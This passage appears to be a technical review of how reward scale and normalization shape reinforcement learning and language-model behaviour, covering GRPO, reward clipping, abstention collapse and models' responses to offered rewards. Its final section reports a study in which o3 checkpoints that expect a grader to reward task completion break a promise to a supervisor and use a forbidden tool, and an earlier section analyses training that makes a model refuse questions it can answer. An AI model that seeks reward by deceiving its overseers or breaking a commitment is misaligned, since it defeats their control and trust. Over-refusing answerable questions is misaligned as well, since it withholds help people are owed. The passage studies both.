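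Many agents estimate this average with a value network, which predicts the return from each state. *ANS* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) explains why reward size affects a value network differently from the learning rate. If the network predicts 2 for a state whose true value is 1, training should lower the prediction. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the true value becomes 10, and training should raise the same prediction instead. A higher learning rate would enlarge the original correction but could not reverse it.

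Scaling up rewards increases the size of the policy network's gradient without changing its direction. The Adam optimizer largely cancels this effect because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. The cancellation requires every term in the gradient to grow by the same factor. A fixed entropy bonus or KL penalty doesn't grow with the rewards, so it loses influence even with Adam.

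Wu and colleagues tested several reward scales on simulated walking robots. They undid the scaling before passing the value network's estimates to the policy, to isolate the effect on the value network. One agent never learned to walk well when rewards were halved, while suitable larger scales allowed learning to succeed where it had failed. They attribute this partly to "dying" units. Units in these networks output zero whenever their input is negative, and a unit stuck at zero stops learning. Small targets push outputs toward zero, so more units get stuck. A higher learning rate also increased the number of stuck units, whereas larger rewards reduced it.

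In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) changed the penalties for agents that defend a simulated company network against one of two attackers. One attacker knows the network's layout and heads for the most important server, while the other explores each part of the network first. The original penalties were 0.1, 1 and 10, depending on the event. The researchers trained 15 agents for each combination of attacker and set of penalties, then scored them all with the original penalties.

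| Penalties during training | Score against the direct attacker | Score against the exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1 and 10 (original) | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| 0.01, 0.1 and 1 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| 1, 10 and 100 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| 0.1, 10 and 100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Against the direct attacker, all four settings ended at about the same score, but agents with enlarged penalties learned faster and those with reduced penalties learned more slowly. Against the exploring attacker, agents with reduced penalties were still doing worse at the end of training. This may be partly because reducing the penalties changed the training objective, and not only because the agents failed to learn. The objective included an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient of 0.01, so dividing the penalties by ten made the bonus ten times as large relative to them.

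The uneven penalties in the last row changed the task. The penalty for restoring a compromised machine, originally 1, went from ten times the smallest penalty to a hundred times. An agent could then do better by leaving minor intrusions alone, which may explain its poor score under the original penalties.

### Clipping and return rescaling in Atari agents

Reward scale became a practical problem when researchers wanted one algorithm to learn many games. DQN, which DeepMind introduced in 2013, learned to play Atari games whose scores differ by orders of magnitude. It replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. As Bates and colleagues explain, this clipping let DQN use the same settings for every game and limited the size of its error gradients.

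Clipping also reduces large rewards to the size of small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points, and eating all four ghosts after a power pellet is worth 3,000, as much as 300 pellets. After clipping, the four ghosts are worth as much as four pellets. An agent that maximizes clipped rewards should therefore pass up the ghosts whenever chasing them means missing more than four pellets.

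Capping rewards can also change the agent's best choice in the two-goal example, where the near goal is worth 4 and the far goal 10. With a cost of 0.1 per step, the far goal yields a net 9.3 and the near goal 3.8. If the designer caps both goal rewards at 1, the far goal yields 0.3 and the near goal 0.8, so the agent should switch to the near goal. With a cost of 1 per step, the agent would walk to the far goal under the original rewards, but it should stay where it is under the capped ones.

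Later agents rescaled returns instead. PopArt, a method from 2016, keeps running estimates of the mean and spread of returns and uses them to normalize the returns that train the value network. Whenever these estimates change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. PopArt applies the same normalization to every return, so 3,000 points are still worth 300 times as much as 10.

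Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested PopArt on Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. Scores ran from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play. When Luo multiplied the rewards by 1,000, a standard agent scored 0.002 and an agent with PopArt scored 0.996. When the rewards were very small, both scored close to zero.

Another method compresses large values with a function such as

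f(x) = √(x + 1) − 1 + 0.001x

for positive x, with a mirror image for negative x. A return of 10 becomes 2.3 and a return of 1,000 becomes 31.6, so the network has to predict a much narrower range. The agent then applies the inverse function to the prediction, which restores the original proportions.

Luo mainly studied Disco103, an update rule that a program discovered by searching for good learning algorithms. Disco103 uses this compression and also carries a memory from one update to the next. On Catch, it scored at least 0.8 with rewards multiplied by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased its memory after every update, it reached that score only for multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

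The memory seems to contain information about the reward scale. Luo shrank new agents' rewards to a thousandth of their normal size and gave these agents the memory of others trained on rewards a thousand times the normal size. The new agents scored 0.02 if the memory stayed fixed and 0.53 if it could keep changing. With a memory from agents trained at the matching scale, they scored about 0.9 either way. The memory's benefit depends on the task, since Disco103 coped with all five tested scales without it on a simplified version of the game Breakout.

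### Group normalization step by step

GRPO, the method behind many of the language-model experiments described so far, has no value network. Instead, it calculates each answer's advantage from the rewards in its group:

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose one of eight answers succeeds and earns R, while the others earn 0. The calculation then runs as follows:

- The mean is R/8.
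- The success is 7R/8 above the mean, and each failure is R/8 below it.
- The standard deviation is √7 × R/8, or about 0.33R.
- The success therefore has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −1/√7, or about −0.38.

R cancels, so a success worth 100 produces the same update as a success worth 1. The advantages depend only on how many answers succeed:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
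|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. Otherwise, the exact advantages depend on the software. For example, the trainer in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which gives a single success among the eight an advantage of 2.47, instead of the 2.65 given by the population standard deviation.

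Normalization also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, which standard GRPO applies separately. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation σ without changing the penalty coefficient β changes the direction of the average update in the same way as multiplying β by σ. If half the answers earn 1 and half earn 0, σ is 0.5. If half earn 0.90 and half earn 0.89, σ is 0.005, so the KL penalty is only a hundredth as strong relative to the original rewards. The designer can no longer set this balance by choosing the size of the reward.

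### How a tiny charge can take over

When half the answers score 0.90 and half score 0.89, the mean is 0.895 and every answer is one standard deviation away from it. The advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for scores of 1 and 0.

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and each token subtracts 0.0001. A short answer has 1,000 tokens and a long one has 1,100, so they lose 0.10 and 0.11. The table compares two groups of eight answers in which half are short.

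| Group | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Short | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All correct | Long | 0.89 | −1.00 |
| Half correct | Correct, short | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Half correct | Correct, long | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Half correct | Wrong, short | −0.10 | −0.99 |
| Half correct | Wrong, long | −0.11 | −1.01 |

An extra 100 tokens lowers an answer's advantage by 0.02 in the mixed group but by 2 in the all-correct group, which is as much as being wrong lowers it in the mixed group. Cutting the token penalty to a tenth would barely change the advantages in the all-correct group.

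The pressure for brevity therefore grows as the model improves. If each answer in a group of eight has an independent 50% chance of being correct, all eight are correct in 0.4% of groups. This share rises to 43% at a success rate of 90% and to 92% at 99%. A penalty that hardly matters at the start of training can dominate later without the designer changing it. Xu and colleagues' search penalties worked the same way, and Lee and colleagues found a similar effect in groups where every answer was wrong.

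The effect fades only when the differences between rewards are extremely small. Software usually adds a constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* uses 0.0001. If the two rewards differed by 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the advantages would shrink to about ±0.33.

### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

The simplest alternative is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO (Liu et al., 2025) does. In the example above, the advantages become ±0.005 in the all-correct group and stay close to ±0.5 in the mixed group, so the token charge keeps the weight the designer gave it.

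Reward noise is another reason to drop the division. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe a reward as an answer's true quality plus a random error. If all the answers to a prompt are equally good, the differences between their rewards are pure error. Dividing by the standard deviation still enlarges them to an average of about 1, as large as real differences in quality on another prompt.

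The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model that gives every answer a finely graded score. Without the division, the model's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts from another test. Across this reward and two others that also encouraged diversity, dropping the division improved 14 of 15 results on five measures of quality and diversity. It had little effect in mathematics, where a program marked answers right or wrong.

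In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping the division by the standard deviation. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is p(1 − p). They prove that this variance limits how sharply the expected reward can curve as the model's parameters change. A learner can safely take longer steps where the expected reward curves less, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the steps on prompts with low variance.

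This also answers part of the objection that GRPO gives too much weight to prompts that are almost always or almost never solved. The division multiplies the average gradient by about 10 at a success rate of 99%, compared with 2 at 50%. But Ge and colleagues show that the original gradient has an upper limit proportional to the variance, which is 25 times smaller at 99% than at 50%. Even after the division, the upper limit on the average update is about five times lower at 99%.

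The proof that normalization speeds up learning assumes right-or-wrong rewards, one correct answer per prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients. It also assumes that learning from one prompt does not interfere with learning from another. In the paper's experiments, gradients from different prompts were nearly independent at first but became more closely related during training.

The practical benefit of dividing by each group's standard deviation depended on the mix of prompts. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math problems, the division made no difference for the first 100 steps. By step 300, accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher on easier problems and 7 points higher on harder ones than without it. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the difference between the methods was no larger than the variation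 between runs.

Ge and colleagues also tried dividing every advantage by the same standard deviation, computed across the whole batch, which preserves the relative sizes of rewards on different prompts. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems once with each method. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than no division but worse than dividing by each group's own standard deviation.

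The two lines of evidence are compatible, because normalization can help when rewards are accurate and prompts vary in difficulty, and hurt when small differences in reward are mostly noise. The token charge is a separate problem because it creates differences in reward that are accurate but much less important than correctness.

Without the division, a task with rewards up to 10 produces larger updates than one with rewards up to 1, so designers have to choose comparable reward scales when they train on several tasks at once. Adam doesn't solve this, because it cancels changes in the scale of the whole gradient but not differences in scale between tasks in the same batch.

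### Normalizing each reward separately

Many designers combine several rewards, such as accuracy, format and brevity. Standard GRPO adds them up before normalizing. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn music into programs, points out that the reward with the largest variance can then dominate the total, even if the designer gave other rewards substantial weights.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes another problem, which involves conflicting rewards. Suppose one answer earns 1 for quality and 0 for brevity, while another earns 0 for quality and 0.98 for brevity. The two answers are almost equally good under the designer's rewards, with totals of 1 and 0.98, but group normalization gives them advantages of +1 and −1.

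*GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward within the group, then adds the results and normalizes the sum across the whole batch. Suppose a prompt has two answers and two possible rewards, each worth 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, the same as if the better answer had earned both. Before normalizing across the batch, *GDPO* gives ±0.71 for one reward and ±1.41 for two, so earning both has a stronger effect.

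*Video-FLAIR* (2026) applies this approach to seven rewards for reasoning about videos, including one for cost. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) uses a similar method because the model learns the required format long before it becomes accurate. The paper argues that the format reward then dilutes the accuracy reward. This dilution can happen only while some answers still have the wrong format, because once all of them earn the same format reward, subtracting the mean removes it.

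Suppose a designer normalizes accuracy and brevity separately, then gives accuracy a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.1. If the answers in a group differ in length, the brevity part of their advantages is typically about 0.1, so brevity can no longer match accuracy just because every answer is correct. But normalization also cancels the penalty per token, so the designer controls brevity's influence only through its weight, and a 2-token difference in one group counts as much as a 2,000-token difference in another.

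*BalCapRL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, proves that standard GRPO treats combinations of rewards the same if they have the same weighted total. For example, an accurate but incomplete caption may get the same advantage as a complete but less accurate one. This is a defect only if the weighted total doesn't match what the designer wants. If it does, the two captions should count equally, and normalizing each reward separately can wrongly favor one of them.

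Normalizing rewards separately can also count the same quality twice. If two rewards nearly always agree, their normalized values together outweigh a third reward that has the same weight as each of them. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* therefore accounts for the correlations between rewards when combining them.

### How a penalty for errors can silence a model

Some of the largest gaps between the designed reward and the learned behavior occur when a model can abstain. Che and colleagues study the rewards behind Chow's rule, which include a penalty of λ for a wrong answer, combined with a KL penalty. They prove that training can lead a model to refuse almost everything, even questions it should answer under Chow's rule.

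They represent the decision to answer by a score v, which gives a probability of answering p = 1/(1 + exp(−v)). For a question that the model would get right with probability q, training changes v in proportion to

p(1 − p) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the score before training. The part (1 + λ)q − λ is the expected reward for answering, and β(v − v₀) is the pull of the KL penalty back toward the original behavior. Both are multiplied by p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 50% to about 0.001 at p = 0.1%. Once the model has almost stopped answering, the reward and the KL penalty therefore lose their influence together.

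This would do little harm if each question had an independent score. Training would then move v toward v₀ + [(1 + λ)q − λ]/β. With λ = 4.5, β = 0.05 and v₀ = 2, the score would approach 11 for a question with q = 0.9 and −11 for one with q = 0.7. The model would answer the easier question and decline the other, as Chow's rule requires.

A real model uses the same parameters for many questions. Suppose it gets half of them right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With λ = 4.5, the expected reward for answering is 0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one. If both kinds share a component of v, the hard questions push that component down far more strongly than the easy ones push it up. The model stops answering hard questions, as it should, but it may also stop answering easy ones.

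The KL penalty is too small to prevent this. If the model originally answers 88% of these questions regardless of difficulty, its average reward is about −1.30 per question. Total abstention gets a reward of 0 and has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or 2.1, from the original decisions about when to answer. With β = 0.05, the penalty is only 0.11. The best policy would answer just the easy questions and get 0.225 before the KL penalty, but training can get stuck near zero reward long before reaching it.

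The collapse can look like progress because the average reward rises from −1.30 toward 0. In the theory, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t training steps. The model can eventually recover, but this may take far longer than a normal training run.

An entropy bonus does not help, because its effect disappears in the same way. Reversing the KL penalty to KL(π_ref‖π) would help, because the penalty for abandoning an answer then grows without limit as that answer becomes rarer.

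The proof of collapse depends on three main conditions:

- Answering every question must lose reward on average, which means that the model's average accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
- Different questions must share a bounded internal measure of confidence, so that hard questions can influence easy ones.
- Abstaining must be an action that the model chooses during training.

The full theorem also requires several technical conditions, including limits on the influence of the KL penalty, which Che and colleagues checked in their runs. An extension to complete written answers assumes that answers and refusals use separate parameters, which isn't true of an ordinary language model.

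### Testing the collapse in language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's first token had to be a marker for either answering or refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. They chose an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation, so group normalization could not have caused the result.

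The researchers tracked 500 questions that the model could answer well and had not been trained on. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to less than 1% in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A matched set of runs had no reward updates on the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them. In these runs, the median probability of answering the 500 questions stayed at practically 100%. This is strong evidence that the reward updates on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones.

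A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, although it initially answered only about half of the questions it could. It gave no answers for roughly 6,000 steps and then recovered. By the end, the median probability of answering was again close to 100%, but the average was only 65%, so the model still refused some questions it could answer. This was a single run, so it shows that recovery is possible but not how long it usually takes.

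### When answers are rare, every penalty becomes 1

Group normalization distorts the rewards in a different way. Once a model abstains most of the time, a group of eight usually contains at most one answer, and the abstentions earn 0. A single correct answer earns 1, which gives it an advantage of √7. A single wrong answer earns −λ, which gives it an advantage of −√7 regardless of the size of λ, just as the size of R canceled for a single success.

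The average advantage of such an answer is

√7 × q − √7 × (1 − q) = √7 × (2q − 1).

This is positive whenever q is above 50%. Every designed penalty therefore has the same effect in training as a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering moves from λ/(1 + λ) to 50%.

With λ = 4.5, a model should answer only if it is at least 82% sure. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.65, but its average advantage is +1.06, so training makes it more common. As answers become more common, groups begin to contain several of them, so the size of the penalty matters again and training makes them less common. Che and colleagues show that the probability of answering such a question can settle at a level that depends on group size, with larger groups leading to fewer answers.

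This was tested with a small decision module attached to a frozen language model. Below a certain answer rate, the size of the penalty made no difference. When the group grew from 64 to 256 samples, that threshold fell by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted factor of 4.

Even when answers are more common, a harsher penalty has a limited effect on the speed of the collapse. In one calculation with q = 0.3, raising the penalty λ from 1 to 9 doubled the push toward abstention, but raising it from 9 to 200 added only about 6%. Without the division by the standard deviation, the push keeps growing in proportion to the expected loss.

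When nearly every reply is an abstention, most groups contain answers that all earn the same reward, so they contribute nothing to the reward update. Discarding these groups and sampling replacements yields more useful updates per training step, but it does not change the total push toward abstention per sampled answer.

### Training confidence reports instead

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

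α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the Brier score, makes honesty the best policy. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is highest when c equals q.

If the Brier score were the only reward, a model could earn more by becoming reliably wrong. An honest model that is right 30% of the time would earn an average of 0.79, while one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence would earn 1. The separate reward α for correct answers prevents this if α is greater than 1. With α = 2, the first model earns an average of 1.39 and the second still earns 1.

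The system abstains only after training, when it withholds any answer whose reported confidence is below Chow's threshold. A designer can then change the penalty λ by changing the threshold, without retraining the model. The probability of answering cannot collapse during training, because the model always answers. Group normalization can still distort the reported confidence slightly, so Che and colleagues recommend subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

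After the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained this way with α = 2, the share of questions the system answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98% of questions, with an accuracy of 94%. The confidence reports came from a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations, so it remains unclear whether the method would work with confidence that a model states in words.

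The tests also used only Qwen models and short factual questions, in a mixture chosen so that answering everything would lose reward. Refusals written in ordinary language, without a special first token, remain untested. Other researchers have reduced false answers with a penalty of λ = 1 without causing widespread refusal. This is consistent with the theory, because group normalization leaves the threshold at 50% for that penalty, and a model that is right more than half the time gains reward by answering everything.

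## Whether trained language models respond to the size of an offered reward

Clipping and normalization change the rewards a model learns from during training. After training, a user can offer the model a reward in the prompt, such as $1,000 for a good essay. A model can be sensitive to one kind of reward but not the other.

### Training rewards and stated rewards

A training reward changes a model's parameters even if the reward isn't in the model's input and the model has no concept of reward. Group normalization can cancel the effect of a reward's size, so training doesn't necessarily teach a model that larger rewards matter more.

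A model responds to a stated reward as it responds to other text, using patterns it learned from human writing and later training. Because people write so much about money, a model may choose $20 over $10 even if none of its training rewards depended on dollars.

Training can teach a language model to adjust its behavior to the size of rewards and costs. Berant and colleagues' assistant, for example, learned to adapt to the costs in its prompt. Without such training, models may respond weakly, as Moon found with stated rewards for abstaining.

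Multiplying every reward and cost in a prompt by the same positive number should not change a risk-neutral agent's behavior, but raising the reward while the cost stays the same should make the agent accept more offers or work harder. A model can therefore err by reacting to the rescaling or by ignoring the larger reward.

### One game at ten scales

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* describes a test of common rescaling with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. In a single round, defecting lowers a player's penalty whatever the other does, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

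The researchers presented the game as a criminal interrogation, told each player that it would last ten rounds and asked the player to minimize its total penalty. They scaled the penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 without changing the rest of the prompt. Five commercial models each played against a copy of themselves in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each player's prompt included one line describing the player as cooperative or selfish. The researchers ran every combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

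The table shows the percentage of cooperative decisions at six of the ten scales. The last column gives the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest percentages across all ten.

| Model | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.1 | 42.7 | 45.2 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 64.4 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
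| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 87.2 | 80.0 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 81.5 | 63.0 | 80.9 | 65.4 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

Each model's cooperation rate changed with the scale of the penalties, which would not happen if only the structure of the game mattered. Grok's rate rose 63.6 points, from 27.4% at the smallest scale to 91.0% at twice the original penalties. GPT also cooperated more at larger scales, Qwen cooperated slightly less, and Claude's and Gemini's rates went up and down. When the researchers randomly reassigned the scale labels, ranges as large as those observed almost never appeared for any of the five models. Averaging the models shrinks the range to 15.4 points because their changes partly cancel.

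The effect also depended on the language of the prompt. Within every model, the range was about twice as large in some languages as in others. English had the largest range for four of the five models, and Grok's range in English was 85.5 points. However, the comparison between languages is flawed because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the player to maximize a reward.

### Stakes or numerals

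Grok's cooperation did not change steadily as the stakes grew. It fell by 18.5 points when the scale doubled from 0.25 to 0.5, then rose by 17.9 when the scale doubled again to 1. It fell by 22 points between 10 and 100 and rose by 21 between 100 and 1,000. Sensitivity to larger penalties does not easily explain these reversals, since it would probably produce a steady change, but a reaction to particular numerals could explain them.

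Much of the change also occurred at scales of 1 or below, where the largest penalty is between 0.1 and 10. In experiments with people, raising the stakes usually has a modest effect, which is most visible when payoffs are large relative to income.

Scale can matter even to a consistent agent, because parts of the prompt, such as the interrogation story, do not grow with the penalties. For example, a model might place a fixed value on cooperating. In a single round, defecting saves 2 or 4 points at the original scale and 2,000 or 4,000 at the largest, so such a model should cooperate less as the penalties grow, but GPT and Grok cooperated more. The predicted decline is less certain over ten rounds, because cooperating now may encourage the other player to cooperate later.

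Results with different one-line descriptions of the players suggest that framing matters too. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty in the prompt exceeds 1, all five models cooperated more when described as "selfish" than as "cooperative". At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when described as "cooperative", as expected. For Gemini, the cooperative description lowered cooperation by 45.6 points at the small scales and raised it by 22.4 at the larger ones.

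Contrary to expectation, Qwen cooperated more often as a selfish player than as a cooperative one at every scale, in 79.8% of decisions compared with 7.2%. The researchers suspect that the story doesn't make clear whether a cooperative prisoner helps the partner or the police.

The number of decimal places does not explain the whole effect. In a small control with Gemini, writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point. Raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 while keeping three decimal places changed it by 9.6 points. The model may still process fractions differently from whole numbers, since fractions are less common as payoffs in text and split into different tokens.

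The evidence therefore suggests that the models respond to numerals and framing rather than to stakes, but it does not identify the mechanism. The researchers propose a version of the game that describes each outcome only by its rank, which would show how much of the behavior depends on the presence of numbers.

### Offering outcomes that a model prefers

The penalties in the prisoner's dilemma had no use outside the game. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, instead offered models outcomes that the models had ranked themselves. Seven models first chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The researchers fitted a ranking to each model's choices, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

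Each model then wrote essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promise. The researchers ran three other comparisons in the same way.

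| Version tested | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. Instructions to try hard produced a reliable gain in 25 of the 28. The models could therefore write better than they ordinarily did, and the judges could detect the improvement. The promised outcome also had some effect, since the models' entries were worse when it was harmful.

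This is a problem for proposals to pay AIs for good behavior, because an outcome that a model consistently chooses may not work as an incentive. But Zhou and Ackerman varied which outcome they offered, not how much of it. A ranking of outcomes also doesn't measure how much a model values them relative to the effort of writing well. A model could choose one outcome over another almost every time and still value the difference too little to work harder for it.

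In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) placed short messages before about 1,300 tasks for five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One message promised a $1,000 reward for success. With that message, the models reported more motivation and, when choosing between two tasks, more often picked the one with the reward, but their performance did not improve consistently.

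Framing the money as a possible loss had a stronger effect than promising it as a gain in four of the five models. Messages calling a task pointless or too difficult reliably reduced effort and quality. Because the promised gain was always $1,000, the experiment does not show whether $10 would have worked as well. In both studies, a reward could influence a model's choices but did not reliably improve its work.

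### Choosing at different prices

Models' choices change as a reward grows and its cost stays fixed. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six older models to accept or reject offers on a user's behalf, such as money for waiting an extra hour. The payments ranged from €0.10 to €1,000. Most models switched sharply from rejecting small payments to accepting larger ones. The table shows the payment at which each model accepted a one-hour wait half the time, under three versions of the prompt.

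| Model | Original prompt | User writes in the first person | Model reasons before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | Under €0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | €1.51 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €3.23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | €0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | €10.50 |

A small change in wording could more than double a model's price or cut it by more than half. Llama's price exceeded €1,000 when the same offer was in Chinese, although it looks stable in the table. Some models rejected payments of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 but accepted nearby amounts. Every model also rejected or undervalued free money in at least one scenario, for example by turning down a payment for waiting zero minutes. The models responded to the numerals and the surrounding words as well as to the size of the payment.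 Because the money went to the user, these prices show how a model judges an offer for someone else, not what would motivate the model.

Models responded in a more orderly way to gambles. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times its average value. They raised the average from $10 to $10 million and recorded how far below it the sure amount could fall before the model preferred to gamble.

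| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every scale.

This again multiplies all the payoffs by the same factor, so a risk-neutral agent's discount would stay at zero. With exponential utility, an agent whose discount was 5% at $10 would reach 33% at $100 and 48% at $1,000, close to the maximum of 50%. The four models became more cautious as the amounts grew, but far more slowly than that.

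This looks more like a response to stakes than the prisoner's dilemma results do, because all four models moved in the same direction and dollar amounts have a meaning outside the experiment. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned human caution about large sums, or that safety training may have taught them to be more careful when the consequences are larger.

The researchers also tested gambles with abstract tokens as payoffs, then added a sentence giving the tokens a consequence. Depending on the version, more tokens meant extra computer processors for an AI or stronger steering of an AI toward helpful behavior, or each token meant $10 for a person. Eight of the nine models changed their choices in at least one case. Of 42 comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were toward the sure amount.

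The shifts were mostly small. When the money went to a person, for example, Gemini accepted a sure amount 0.67 tokens lower than before in place of a gamble averaging 10. GPT-5.6 did not react to any of the consequences. The researchers used only one exchange rate for money and gave none for processors or steering, so the results show the effect of adding a consequence but not of making it larger.

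### One offer or several

A model's response to an amount can depend on whether it also sees other amounts. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how gains and losses of £0.20 to £12 would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When each amount came in a separate prompt, the ratings for nine models were roughly proportional to the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37, so a tenfold increase in money multiplied the rating by only 1.02 to 2.3.

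When two of these models rated all the amounts in one prompt, the power rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so a tenfold increase in the amount multiplied the rating by 7 to 10.

The models mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. Five of the nine took a gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. The models' own ratings did not reliably explain these choices better than the amounts did. A model might therefore react almost identically to £1 and £10 when they are offered separately, yet choose the £10 whenever both are offered together.

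Models may also pick the larger amount just by doing arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues found that early OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when they were shown all the guaranteed amounts together or explained their reasoning first. Newer models were close to risk neutral in these small gambles under almost all conditions. The researchers suspect that models increasingly solve such gambles by calculating expected value. A model can do this calculation correctly even if the offered reward has no effect on how hard it works.

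### What a model believes its grader rewards

A stated reward may also have little effect because the model has no reason to expect to receive it. Beliefs about a grader, the process that scores a model's answers, relate more closely to the model's training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because of beliefs about what a grader will reward.

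Researchers used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. They used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt, or recognize a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

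In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each copy, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. If the late checkpoint had followed the leadership, it would have broken the promise more often in the right-hand column. The 87% was close to this checkpoint's rate before it learned the new beliefs, so most of the gap came from the copy that expected a reward for honesty.

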